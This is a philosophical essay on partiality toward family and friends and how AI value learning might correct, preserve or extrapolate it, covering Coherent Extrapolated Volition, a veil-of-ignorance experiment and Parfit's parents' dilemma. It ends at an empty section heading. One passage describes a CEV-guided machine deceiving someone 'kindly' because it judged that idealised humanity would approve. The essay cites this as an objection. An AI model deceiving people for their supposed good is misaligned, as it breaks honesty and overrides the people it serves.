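Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton has misplaced the problem, which lies in the conditions under which a person would end a relationship as well as in his motives within it. In their example, an ambitious philosopher befriends a famous professor. He comes to act out of real affection, but would drop the professor if the friendship stopped helping his career. Baker and Maguire agree that something is wrong there, but think conditions based on morality are less damaging than conditions based on ambition. For example, a specialist in a rare disease may have good friends who all know that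 an outbreak could send her overseas indefinitely and at short notice.

I agree with the specialist that a friendship can survive a willingness to leave it if morality requires. But that condition matters a great deal in a machine, because the system would keep Ruth's partiality only as long as it passed a periodic, impartial review. Someone who thinks the partiality is right in itself will want a different foundation for preserving it.

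### The agent's projects

Philosophers who think that relationships directly give reasons disagree about where the reasons come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes three answers from Simon Keller: the agent's projects, the relationship, or the other person. Any of these answers can support Ruth's choice, but a machine would have to store different things to preserve each.

Williams is the usual source for the projects view. People have what he calls ground projects, the commitments that give their lives shape and meaning, and a relationship gives someone reasons because it is one of these projects. On this view, Ruth should save her daughter because raising her is a large part of Ruth's life.

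Samuel Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) argues that people should do what is best overall but may give their own concerns extra weight. In a simple version, an agent may multiply the value of whatever matters specially to her by some number M. If M is 3 and each life counts as 1, Ruth may save her daughter rather than two strangers, because 3 is more than 2, but not rather than four. She may also save the two strangers, since she doesn't have to give her daughter extra weight.

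To preserve this, a machine would need a record of what each person has built a life around, a value for M, and a way to mark several acts as permissible without ranking them. The standard reward model includes none of these.

The main problem with the projects view is that it bases a parent's reason to save a child on the parent's own projects. Ruth's daughter needs saving because of what will happen to the girl, and the effect on Ruth's plans seems irrelevant. The view also excuses bad parents. If a father has never taken any interest in his son, rescuing the son serves none of his projects, so a machine that had learned only people's projects would assign him no special responsibility to do it.

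### The relationship itself

On the relationships view the neglectful father does have a reason, which is that he is the boy's father. Niko Kolodny belongs to this camp, as the title of his 2003 paper "Love as Valuing a Relationship" suggests, and so does Scheffler in later work, where he argues from what it means to value a relationship:

1. We have good reason to value certain relationships for their own sake.
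2. Valuing a relationship for its own sake partly consists in seeing it as a source of special obligations, which are duties owed to particular people and not to everyone.
3. Therefore we have good reason to see ourselves as having special obligations.

People often talk as if a relationship is a reason in itself. If someone is asked why they are driving to the airport at five in the morning, "She's my mother" is a complete answer. Adding that mothers are vulnerable, or that there was an implicit promise, seems to give more justification than the question needs.

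The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests the argument with an imagined case in which your neighbours start a reading group, declare everyone on the west side of town a member, and expect you at meetings. You and they would both benefit if you went, so you seem to have reason to value your membership, but you neglect no duty by staying at home. The argument therefore needs an account of which relationships create duties. It also has its own problem of focus. If a friend and a stranger are drowning and your reason to save the friend is the friendship, you can sound worried about losing a friendship rather than about your friend.

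A system that preserved the relationships view would need information about people's relationships with one another, including enough history to distinguish a friend from a mere contact. It would also need to represent which kinds of relationship give reasons for partiality, and how strong those reasons are. Ratings of isolated answers contain little of this information. For example, a prompt that mentions "my brother" does not show whether the brothers are still in touch.

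### The particular person

Keller locates the reason in the other person. On this view, Ruth should save her daughter because the girl is valuable and is drowning. This gets the focus right, but the strangers are also valuable and drowning, so the view seems to explain why Ruth should save any of them, but not why she should save her daughter first.

Several philosophers answer that relationships intensify reasons that exist anyway. In symbols, the strength of agent a's reason to help person i is

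R(a, i) = k(a, i) × uᵢ

where uᵢ is how much the help would benefit i, and k is 1 for strangers and higher for people close to a. The strangers' needs keep their full value, and the daughter's need counts for more when Ruth is the one deciding. If k is 3 for Ruth's daughter, her reason to save the girl has strength 3 and her reason to save the two strangers has strength 2. For Ines, who is nobody's mother on that ferry, the strengths are 1 and 2.

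This would be the easiest of the three accounts to build. A machine could learn one table of what benefits people, which is the same for everyone, and another of how much each relationship intensifies a reason. Engineers could then inspect and revise the second table without changing the first. But there is no agreed explanation of why relationships intensify reasons, and some duties don't fit the formula. We owe friends loyalty, for example, but not because friendship intensifies a general reason to be loyal to everybody, since there is no such reason. A machine would need separate rules for such duties.

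The choice between the last two accounts would affect the everyday advice a machine gives. Suppose Ruth's closest friend has a job offer abroad that would be good for her but would probably end the friendship. A machine that had learned to protect the relationship would have some reason to help Ruth talk her friend out of going, while one that had learned to care about the friend would help Ruth support the move. The second response seems better, which is some evidence for Keller's view, although a defender of the relationships view can reply that valuing a friendship properly includes wanting the friend to flourish.

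### Graded love and communal ethics

Partiality is also central to moral traditions that have had to work out how much of it is too much. Confucians hold that love should be graded, strongest for one's parents and weaker for more distant people. Mencius defended this idea in the fourth century BC against the followers of Mozi, who wanted people to care for everyone equally.

Axtell, in *Partiality Traps and our Need for Risk-Aware Ethics and Epistemology*, describes a modern account of moral growth by the Confucian scholar Tu Weiming. Tu pictures concentric circles around the self, and a person grows morally by taking to heart the interests of people in wider circles. The family comes first because it is where people get beyond egoism, but they can also get stuck there. Tu says that someone who extends sympathy only to his parents has taken only the first step, and he calls this nepotism.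 Stopping at one's neighbourhood is parochialism, and stopping at one's country is chauvinistic nationalism.

Under graded love, concern for others weakens with distance but never ends. A machine that preserved graded love would give everyone some weight, and would also have to treat people's present judgements as a stage in their development. Ratings make this hard, because a rater who puts family first gives the same ratings whether he is moving towards a wider concern or has settled where he is.

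Axtell also warns about the social roles on which Confucian ethics relies. Societies have often assigned roles by sex or inherited rank. A system that learned what daughters owe their fathers from a society with strict ideas about daughters would learn those ideas too.

Afro-communitarian ethics, which philosophers have developed from moral ideas widespread in sub-Saharan Africa, begins with the claim that people become fully persons by living well with others. Partiality follows, since people live most closely with only a few others. In moderate forms, such as the one the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye defended, individuals also keep rights that the community must respect.

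A moderate partialist can condemn nepotism without abandoning partiality, though critics charge that an ethic of this kind encourages officials to give public jobs to the relatives they owe so much. For the partialist, kinship matters because relatives share a life and care about one another's good. An official has a weaker relationship of the same sort with the citizens who depend on his office, and he betrays it when he gives his cousin a contract or pays his cousin's school fees from the school budget. He may still pay those fees from his own salary.

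This answer needs another premise, because a weak tie to many people might still matter less than a strong tie to one. The most plausible premise is that taking office amounts to a promise to the public, and promises also create special obligations.

### What a corrected machine leaves out

Someone unsure about all these moral views might still favour preservation because of what value learning is for:

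1. A value-learning system should aim at what the people it learns from value.
2. Much of what people value is particular. A parent wants this child to live, and an equally happy replacement would not do.
3. A system that gives everyone equal weight does not aim at such things except as instances of the general good.
4. Therefore it no longer represents the people it learned from.

The stylised scores used earlier show how large the misrepresentation could be. With the raters' own weights, saving the daughter scores 1 point higher than the alternative, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that about 73% of raters will prefer it. With equal weights, it scores 1 point lower, and the prediction falls to about 27%. If 70% of raters actually prefer saving the daughter, the corrected model underestimates that share by about 43 percentage points.

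A supporter of correction will reply that describing people's values and acting on them are separate jobs. A system could use an accurate model of Ruth to predict what she wants, and use equal weights to decide what to do. This reply is sound, and it shows that the first premise needs defending. But it would still be dishonest for the designer to tell Ruth that such a system acts on her values. The argument for preserving her partiality also remains strong when she has asked a machine to act for her. Someone who hires a lawyer doesn't expect him to give the other side equal weight, however fair-minded he is. The argument is much weaker when the machine controls the only lifeboat.

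A system that represents people's values faithfully also has to represent people like the philosopher Asma (2012), who says in *Against Fairness* that he would press a button to save his son even if it killed ten strangers, a million, or everyone else. He thinks that moralists have wrongly divided our values into selfishness and fairness and left out the bonds of affection, which are neither. He may be right about that, but his choice about the button is a poor example for a machine to learn from. If it is a preference about his own son, it sets him against every other parent, and if it is a norm for all parents, it lets any of them kill his son by pressing a button first to save their own child. This is a reason to preserve the partial norms that people are willing to extend to each other, and to be much warier of their first-person preferences.

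A 2026 proposal would base the target of value learning on evolutionary psychology, which explains behaviour by the problems our ancestors faced. It would define human values as whatever preferences about outcomes people evolved to have. Each person's preferences include the welfare of their kin, since evolution favours creatures that help their relatives. People also evolved a sense of fairness that lets unrelated families live together, each respecting the others' interests when those don't directly conflict with its own. Under the proposal, a machine should serve the well-being of roughly every member of society equally, which now means all of humanity.

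The machine would therefore record that Ruth wants her daughter saved above all, but would give her wish no more weight than the wishes of the strangers' mothers. This preserves partiality in the machine's description of people but not in its own priorities. The proposal offers little help in the ferry case, where the families' interests directly conflict. It also concedes that evolved moral intuitions rank only some outcomes against others, so many complete sets of values would fit them, and that much of the field consists of plausible but hard-to-test hypotheses.

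### Kin, race and nation

Many people have favoured their own race as confidently as they favoured their own children, and thought it right. If a machine should keep partiality because people hold it, it seems the machine should have kept racial partiality too. Paul Gomberg applies this objection to patriotism, arguing that favouring compatriots is no more justified than racism.

Asma replies that vicious groups don't discredit group loyalty in general, just as some bad motorcycle gangs don't show that all of them are corrupt. This is fair, but a designer needs a way to tell which loyalties are vicious.

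One criterion is that there must be an actual relationship. Two strangers with the same skin colour have no shared history, have made each other no promises, and may never meet again. They have no relationship to give them a reason for partiality, as the relationships view requires, or to strengthen a reason, as Keller's view requires. This criterion rules out much racial favouritism, but not loyalty within racist organisations, whose members may know one another well.

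Ronald Dworkin proposed a stricter test of whether a group's members have obligations to each other. The members must regard those obligations as special to the group, owed personally by each member to every other, and rooted in concern for one another's well-being. They must also suppose that the group's practices show equal concern for all members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a white supremacist organisation could pass this test. Requiring that people choose their ties would not help much either, because it would exclude whatever we owe our parents and siblings as well as ties based on race.

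David Miller's conditions are better. He holds that special obligations arise only from relationships that are valuable in themselves, and only where the attachment does not inherently involve injustice. They generally allow for families and friendships, but rule out racist organisations. However, they depend on a prior idea of justice, which partiality cannot supply.

Partialists also limit what a good relationship can justify. W. D. Ross thought that we owe our families and friends something on top of what we owe everyone, so gaining a friend does not reduce our duties to strangers. He also thought that other moral considerations can outweigh these special obligations. If your dearest friend turns out to be a serial killer, you have some reason to protect him but a much stronger reason to call the police.

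Partiality based on nationality is the hard case. Fellow citizens share institutions and burdens, and Miller defends a reasonable partiality toward them. But compatriots in rich countries are often well off, while many people abroad lack basic necessities. Partialists disagree about how much favouritism is justified given this difference, so a designer who adopted all their criteria would still have to decide how much to allow.

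He would also have to apply the criteria himself, because ratings don't record whether a rater preferred an answer because it helped his cousin or because it helped his race. Any defensible form of preservation therefore includes some correction. This correction discards weights that rest on the wrong kind of tie or permit too much, but unlike the impartialist's, it leaves the other weights unequal.

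Even checking that a kind of tie is legitimate may let racial favouritism back in, because most people's relatives share their race. Suppose a town is half white and half black, 90 of its 100 managers are white, and each manager gives one job to a relative. About 90 of the jobs will go to white people, though no manager has considered anyone's race. A machine that learned to approve of each appointment would reproduce the pattern, and checking that cousins are a legitimate kind of tie would not reveal it. The partialist has to object that the managers had no right to treat the jobs as their own to give.

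## The case for letting idealised human reflection decide

Correction and preservation both require a designer to decide in advance how far Ruth may favour her daughter. The designer may decide wrongly, and philosophers don't agree on the answer. Extrapolation would instead defer to what people would conclude on reflection.

People already help each other by considering what the other person would want if they knew more. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond that is in box B, but guesses wrongly and asks for box A. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has followed his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what they would choose without limitations such as Fred's ignorance.

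Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to all of humanity. Yudkowsky proposed it as the goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. His essay describes the goal but not how to build a machine that could pursue it.

### How the extrapolation works

The AI would start from the wishes of every living human. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, gives everybody equal weight, including young children and members of tribes that have never heard of AI. Animals, the dead and people not yet born would affect the result only as far as living people care about them after extrapolation.

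The AI would then model how people's wishes would change under four conditions:

- They know more, as Fred would if he knew which box held the diamond.
- They think faster and better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might see an easier way after another week's thought.
- They are more the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.
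- They have "grown up farther together", so that the AI models people who have gone on talking to and influencing one another, and not each person alone in a padded cell.

Next, the AI would look for agreement, giving more weight to wishes that are strong and settled. Such a wish held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also suggests that preventing an outcome should take less agreement than bringing one about, although by the end of the essay he is no longer sure that these rules belong in the starting design.

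Where people's extrapolated wishes disagree, the AI should generally leave the matter alone. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the AI to stop a rogue machine from turning them into paperclips, so it should do that, but they would disagree about pizza toppings, so it should not interfere with those. If people's extrapolated wishes agreed on nothing, the designers would probably have defined extrapolation badly, and the AI should shut down safely so that they can reconsider. If those wishes agreed on some procedure other than CEV, the AI would replace CEV with that procedure.

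### Ruth after reflection

This procedure does not specify how much Ruth may favour her daughter. If she knew more, she would know the two strangers' names, who was waiting for them at home, and how mothers came to love their own children best. Whether the origin of that love should change her mind is a separate question. With more time to think, she could work through Singer's argument and Williams's complaint about having one thought too many.

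Her wish to be a better person might lead her to want strangers' deaths to upset her more, or it might make her horrified at the idea of becoming a mother who counts how many people she could save before swimming to her child. Growing up farther together would add years of conversation with Ines and with the strangers' families, all of whom would have changed too.

Ruth might therefore come to care enough about the strangers to save them. She might hear every argument and still endorse her partiality. Or she might campaign for ferries to carry more lifeboats while still believing that any parent may row to their own child first. A designer would rule out the last two results by correcting her judgement today, and the first by preserving it unchanged.

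The AI must also combine one parent's wishes with everyone else's. Yudkowsky points out that opposed hatreds cancel, while the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. Parents' wishes partly cancel, since each parent wants a lifeboat seat for their own child, but the AI could still act on any norm that all the parents shared.

If they shared no norm, leaving the matter alone would let Ruth choose for herself, which in practice preserves her partiality. But the AI can't leave the matter alone when it is steering the only lifeboat. Arbital discusses a similar problem in which you can bring two people only one kind of juice, and there is no kind they both like. It suggests tossing a coin, which is what Taurek would do with the lifeboat.

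### Why people who disagree might accept it

People who disagree about partiality may still agree on how to settle the question. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Each would object to an AI with the other's figure built in, and both would object to a compromise figure, but they could agree to give the AI good rules for weighing evidence. Similarly, a follower of Singer and a follower of Williams might both accept CEV, each expecting extrapolated humanity to agree with them.

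Yudkowsky also argues from humility. He imagines terrorists who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear getting it wrong. He would advise them to extrapolate everyone's wishes, including his, rather than build in their own values. They would give him the same advice, so he thinks he should take it. A designer who believes in impartiality could reason similarly about a designer from a clan-based society, since neither would want the other to make their own view, whether equal concern or clan loyalty, permanent.

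Extrapolation can also be a theory of what "right" means. LessWrong's page on extrapolated volition describes a view on which Ruth, when she asks whether she acted rightly, is asking what her present way of deciding would lead her to conclude if she knew more, considered more arguments and understood herself better. The page names Rawls, Harsanyi and Railton among those who held similar views. If this theory is correct, the extrapolated answer is the right answer for her. Sidgwick would disagree, since he thought reason itself requires equal concern. He would take the extrapolated answer as, at best, good evidence of what is right.

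The comparison with the electron is weaker than it looks because an electron has one mass, while there may be no answer about partiality that Ruth and Asma would both reach. Arbital concedes that people probably do not all have the same underlying moral questions.

### If most people would still ignore outsiders

Extrapolation might not make most people kinder. In 2004 Yudkowsky worried that only 20% of humanity might care about niceness. The rest could then vote to let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them, since this would not harm the voters. In a later version, which Arbital calls the "selfish bastards" problem, 90% of people would, even after extrapolation, endorse a world in which they have rights themselves but may create and hurt artificial people.

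People could vote this way without being selfish in the ordinary sense. They might be devoted parents who care only about their families, and the artificial people would have no relatives among the voters.

Arbital describes a possible remedy in stages:

1. The AI works out everyone's CEV.
2. It works out the CEV of those who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, and this contributors' CEV votes yes or no on the result. If the vote is yes, the AI acts on everyone's CEV.
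3. If the vote is no, the AI works out everyone's CEV again. This time it leaves out any part of a person's decision-making that, given unchecked power, would neither consult other people's wishes nor care about their welfare.
4. The contributors' CEV votes on this fallback. If the vote is yes, the AI acts on it. Otherwise the AI shuts down safely and people reconsider.

Before each vote, the AI removes any hope the contributors have of getting something better by voting no. They are supposed to judge only whether the result is too horrible to allow.

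This is partly another way to correct the result. Yudkowsky's original essay let the programmers stop the system but not steer it, because adjusting the result until it looked right would defeat the purpose. He thought they might be allowed three attempts at most. The two votes can produce only three outcomes, so the contributors have about as little influence. But the fallback also includes a moral standard that the designers chose beforehand, which makes the result more impartial than people's own extrapolated wishes.

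But the standard is low. Ruth would pass, because she cares whether the strangers drown even though she saves her daughter first. Asma might lose the part of himself that would let everyone else die to save his son. The fallback therefore requires some concern for others but not equal concern, much like the minimum weight that the history of slavery supports.

Arbital defends the filter on the grounds that people who think it acceptable to act unilaterally cannot complain when others unilaterally exclude them. This works against someone who would disregard everybody, but less well against the 90%, who might respect every human being and disregard only artificial people. The filter excludes them only if "others" includes artificial people, which they dispute. If it does not, only the contributors' second vote can block the majority's view, and the contributors may share that view.

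### Who gets a vote

A commenter on Arbital's page disputes the equal weights. A rich person might propose weighting people by their present influence, and a mother of many children might want votes for future generations. Others might include every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate, or everyone who has ever lived. The commenter doesn't think any of these schemes, including equal votes for the living, is the obvious one for everybody to settle on.

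The commenter also argues that one reason given for CEV, to stop people fighting over AI, counts against it. The natural approach to that aim is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement, whereas equal votes would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. AI might create so much wealth that people who simply want happy, normal lives would not mind. But many people also have wishes about how the rest of the world should go, and those would still conflict.

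This objection works well against equal votes as a peace settlement, since powerful people can always demand more for their cooperation. A better defence is that being rich or having worked on the project doesn't make anyone's wishes deserve more weight. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) makes the related argument that if humanity should choose its own future, it must also choose the goal of any system that would determine that future. But both defences rely on an impartial premise. CEV is therefore impartial about who gets a vote but leaves open how they use it, so Ruth may use hers to benefit her daughter.

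Partiality even affects who is included. Arbital favours counting young children and others who cannot yet take part, partly because their relatives might otherwise be offended. That reason doesn't apply to animals, which have no relatives who could complain. Arbital argues that if we ought to give animals a vote, extrapolated humans will decide to do so, whereas including them from the start might make a mistake permanent.

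Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, replies that nobody would accept this argument for extrapolating only the values of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built the AI. Men might give women's interests equal weight after ideal reflection, but women would be taking a serious risk by relying on that. Moret thinks animals would be at greater risk, because people care more about those who are close and similar to them, and that tendency might survive extrapolation. This is a strong reply to the claim that reflection will correct any mistake about whom to include.

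### Choosing principles behind a veil of ignorance

John Rawls's veil of ignorance also idealises people's judgement, but by removing knowledge instead of adding it. According to *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases*, people behind the veil choose principles for their society without knowing their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities or education. Harsanyi's observer, who might turn out to be anyone, is in a similar position. Rawls predicted that people behind the veil would protect whoever was worst off, while Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise the overall return.

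Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) tested how people would choose principles for an AI assistant in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people online for five studies and excluded about 400 who misunderstood the task. Each participant harvested trees for a cash bonus in a group of four whose other members were really computer programs. Some fields had more trees than others. The participant chose whether the assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. In one condition, participants chose behind the veil, before learning which field was theirs, and in the other they already knew.

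People behind the veil were more likely to choose the principle of helping the worst off in four of the five studies. In the two largest, their odds of choosing it were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high as among those who knew their field. Multiplying the odds by 2.6 would raise a share of 50% to about 72%. There was no clear effect in the fifth study, where the researchers replaced the descriptions with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the results.

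The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked what they would choose for another, hypothetical round. Some who had chosen to help the worst off would now have earned more by switching. In the second study, 66% of those who had made that choice behind the veil kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. Among participants who had chosen to collect as many trees as possible, 29% of those behind the veil and 33% of those who had known their field kept their choice. The last two studies found no clear difference between the two groups in how often people kept their choices.

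Participants' explanations suggest that they cared about fairness, not just about protecting themselves in case they got a bad field. In the first study, whether they mentioned fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%.

These results are encouraging for anyone who wants people to choose principles they will stand by even when those principles disadvantage them. But they provide little evidence about kin bias. The players were strangers, and both principles were impartial, so nobody could choose to let each player direct the assistant to their own family. The second choice came only minutes after the first, which allowed far less reflection than Yudkowsky had in mind.

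Anyone designing an experiment about kin would have to decide what the veil hides. Suppose Ruth's sister is one of the players. If Ruth knows which field her sister has, she can choose the principle that favours her sister. If she doesn't know, she may choose to protect the worst-off player in case that player is her sister. If, like Harsanyi's observer, she could be any of the players, each with a sister of their own, she might prefer a rule that lets everyone help their family.

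Rawls did not apply the method to every choice. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes his principles as a moral basis for the main institutions of society, which determine people's liberties and opportunities. Those principles might govern how a coastguard allocates lifeboats without settling which child Ruth should swim to.

### Does reflection widen concern?

Supporters of extrapolation often expect it to make people care about a wider circle. Yudkowsky thinks most people wish they were better, though he admits that his impression is worthless as evidence. He also points to the progress people have made on slavery and racial segregation. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* quotes the philosopher Michael Smith, who argued in 1994 that we have reason to expect fully rational people to converge, because moral argument has tended to produce agreement.

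Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill give several reasons for doubt in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). People often agree because disagreeing would have bad consequences for them. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Liberal values may also have spread because they suited industrial economies, and if so, they might stop spreading once AI has changed the economy. Some past progress also came from excluded groups campaigning for themselves, and animals such as chickens cannot do that.

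They also argue that people may agree now only because they have reflected so little. Two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close together after ten metres, but not after a hundred miles. Better advice from AI would correct people's factual and logical mistakes, but they could still start from different values and trust different ways of reflecting. Two parents who now differ slightly about how much a stranger matters might differ enormously after a thousand years of thought. *Positive Alignment* (2026) also declines to assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that alignment should seek a hidden goal shared by all of humanity.

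Reflection might even narrow some people's concern. Someone who says she cares about everyone equally may have picked up this view from people she admires. On reflection, she might find that she cares by degrees, and that trying to care equally has made her miserable and left her friends and family with less of her help. Moral concern has narrowed before. Many societies believed they owed duties to gods and dead ancestors, and most people who have dropped those duties don't regard this as a loss. People rarely notice such a change, because what they have stopped caring about no longer seems to matter.

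A child still dies of malaria however tiring it is to care about her, but that reply will persuade only someone who already cares about her and thinks the effort is worth making. If reflection works from what people already care about, it may widen some people's concern and narrow other people's.

Even the historical widening of concern may be partly an illusion. As people become richer, their families are more often safe and well, so they have more to spare for strangers even if their priorities have not changed. A mother who gives generously to distant strangers may still save her daughter first on a sinking ferry, where she cannot save everyone.

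More knowledge should at least remove exclusion that depends on false beliefs, such as the belief that another race feels less pain. Ruth's partiality doesn't depend on such a belief. She already knows that the strangers can suffer as much as her daughter, so there is little reason to expect that more facts alone would stop her favouring her daughter.

### Acting on a guess

Until someone can carry out the full extrapolation, a machine that appeals to idealised reflection is acting on its own guess about the result. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) instead proposes collecting what people care about into an explicit target. Others can audit this target before a machine acts on it, which they can't do with Ruth's idealised wishes.

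The result of CEV itself would also be hard to check. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would see the predicted outcome and either approve or veto it. But he notes that many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, including by some of its moral progress. A judge who loves his own children best might veto a future in which parents treat all children alike, and it would be hard to tell whether he had prevented a disaster or an improvement.

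*Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because even the limits on what the machine may do depend on what people would want. A machine following CEV would carry out a kindly deception if it concluded that idealised humanity would approve. The paper proposes fixed requirements, including honesty, that no extrapolated wish can override. If honesty were required, a machine could not trick Ruth into saving the strangers by telling her that her daughter was already safe, even if it believed that a wiser Ruth would want it to.

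Yudkowsky also thinks that ordinary helpers should not extrapolate beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at predicting such things and too fond of interfering in other people's lives for those people's own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. The same rule seems right for an assistant that works for Ruth today. It can tell her that there are two people in the water on the other side of the ferry, and if she still swims to her daughter, it should help her get there.

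## The case for impartial institutions and partial persons

It could be right for an assistant to help Ruth swim to her daughter and also right for a coastguard system to send the only lifeboat to the two strangers. The assistant is part of Ruth's private life, while the lifeboat is for anyone who might need it. Many philosophers draw roughly this line, holding that public rules and offices should be impartial but that people are largely free to favour their own elsewhere. A designer who agrees can give different machines different degrees of partiality, but has to work out what job each machine is doing.

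### Two levels of impartiality

The political philosopher Brian Barry gave this view its usual terms in the 1990s, and *Second-order Impartiality and Public Sphere* (Sládeček, 2016) explains them. First-order impartiality requires people, in their everyday conduct, to treat a stranger's claims exactly as they treat their own and their family's. Second-order impartiality applies to the rules and institutions people live under, and requires that nobody could reasonably reject them as a basis for free agreement. People want to choose their friends, raise their children and pursue their own projects, so they could reasonably reject rules that left them no discretion in these matters. Second-order impartiality therefore permits plenty of first-order partiality.

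Barry's standard resembles Hooker's impartial assessment of rules, but it gives each person something like a veto. A rule that helps most people a little and ruins a few might do the most good overall and still fail, because the few could reasonably reject it. Barry complains, in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that consequentialism takes a standard that common sense applies only to judges and bureaucrats doing their jobs and extends it to all of life.

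The same person may be partial in one role and have to be impartial in another. In Sládeček's example, a parent may look after her own children rather than other people's, but must be impartial when judging a competition that her child has entered.

Hooker distinguishes the two situations with a test from John Cottingham, based on whose resources the person is using. A judge who rules for her cousin and an admissions officer who saves a place for a friend's daughter are giving away things they hold in trust. Cottingham compares this to feeding one's cat somebody else's cream. By this test, Ruth may spend her own strength on reaching her daughter, but a coastguard officer may not favour his own daughter when he sends out the lifeboat. Hooker thinks impartial benevolence should guide officials only among options that don't involve murder, fraud or other prohibited acts.

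Public roles should be stricter partly because people who take office accept an obligation to serve particular functions and groups. In *Ruthlessness in Public Life*, Nagel thinks this doesn't explain why public obligations differ from private ones in such a regular way. He says that morality combines a concern with what will happen and a concern with what one is doing. The second concern includes limits on how we may treat others and the freedom for each person to have a life without constantly serving the general good. But "institutions are not persons and do not have private lives", so they have much less claim to that freedom. Their design should therefore give more weight to results and to impartiality.

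Nagel also warns that impartiality can make officials look better than they are. Officials are punished for using their power to enrich their families, and those who avoid this can come to feel that nothing else they do in office counts against them personally. He had in mind the American statesmen who ran the Vietnam War. A machine with no relatives could gain a similarly undeserved reputation for integrity.

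In his later book *Equality and Partiality*, Nagel proposed a moral division of labour. Cohen (1993), in a review of the same title, explains that institutions would meet the demands we recognise when we view everyone's life as equally important, and leave individuals enough room to pursue their own concerns. But these institutions need the support of the same partial individuals, and Nagel thought that democratic politics encourages people to use public institutions for private advantage.

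### What partial people might agree to

Partial people can have good reason to support an impartial scheme, even if they care very little about strangers. Suppose that 1,000 donors can each make a gift that lowers the giver's well-being by 1 unit and raises a stranger's by 10. Each donor gives her own well-being a weight of 1 and everyone else's, including the other donors', a weight of 0.01.

A donor deciding alone values the stranger's gain at 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. This is less than her cost of 1, so she keeps her money. If she is instead voting on whether all 1,000 donors should give, the calculation changes:

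- She values the strangers' gains at 0.01 × 10 × 1,000 = 100.
- She values the costs at 1 for herself and 0.01 × 999 = 9.99 for the other donors, or 10.99 altogether.

She should vote for the scheme. To give alone, she would need to weight strangers at more than 0.1, but to support the scheme she needs only a weight above 1/9,001, or about 0.00011.

Nobody becomes more generous in this example. Each donor would still like to be exempt, since dropping out would save her 1 and remove a benefit she values at 0.1. The scheme therefore needs something like a tax. It also needs to be effective, because if waste reduced each stranger's gain from 10 to 1, the donor would value the total gains at 10 and should narrowly vote against the scheme.

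A system that learned only from these donors' private conduct would find no gifts and might infer that they would oppose public aid, while one that learned only from their votes might infer that they wanted it to give away their savings. To avoid both mistakes, it would have to infer how much weight the donors give to other people's interests and track whether each donor was acting alone or deciding for everyone.

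Derek Parfit described a related problem for parents in *Reasons and Persons*, published in 1984. Suppose Ruth can give her daughter a benefit of 1 or give Ines's son a benefit of 2, and Ines has the matching choice. The children would receive:

| | Ines helps her son | Ines helps Ruth's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth helps her daughter** | daughter 1, son 1 | daughter 3, son 0 |
| **Ruth helps Ines's son** | daughter 0, son 3 | daughter 2, son 2 |

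Ruth's daughter gets 1 more if Ruth helps her, whatever Ines does. The same is true of Ines and her son. If each mother helps her own child, each child gets 1, although each could have had 2. Parfit calls a morality that leads to such results directly collectively self-defeating, because when everyone follows it successfully, everyone thereby does worse by its own standards.

Even if each mother cares somewhat about the other's child, both may still favour their own. If Ruth gives her daughter a weight of 3 and Ines's son a weight of 1, and her help would do the boy twice as much good, then helping her daughter is worth 3 to her and helping the boy is worth 2. But she values the result of both mothers favouring their own at 3 + 1 = 4, and the result of both helping the other's child at 6 + 2 = 8, so her partiality itself gives her a reason to want an agreement with Ines.

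Parfit thought common-sense morality should change so that parents help each other's children in such cases when enough others will do the same. This is a smaller change than adopting equal concern, and it wouldn't require Ruth to leave her daughter on the ferry, where nobody is offering to save the girl in return.

Kidney exchange programs arrange matches across all the couples enrolled, even though each donor acts out of love for one person. A man may want to give his wife a kidney but have the wrong blood group, and another couple may have the reverse problem. Each donor can then give to the other's spouse. Hospitals often schedule the operations for the same time so that no donor can back out once their own spouse has received a kidney.

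Personal assistants could make Parfit's problem worse. If Ruth and Ines each had one that did what was best for its user's child, taking the other's behaviour as given, the assistants would leave each child with 1. Even a thoroughly partial assistant should therefore be able to propose and keep agreements.

### Special duties as assigned work

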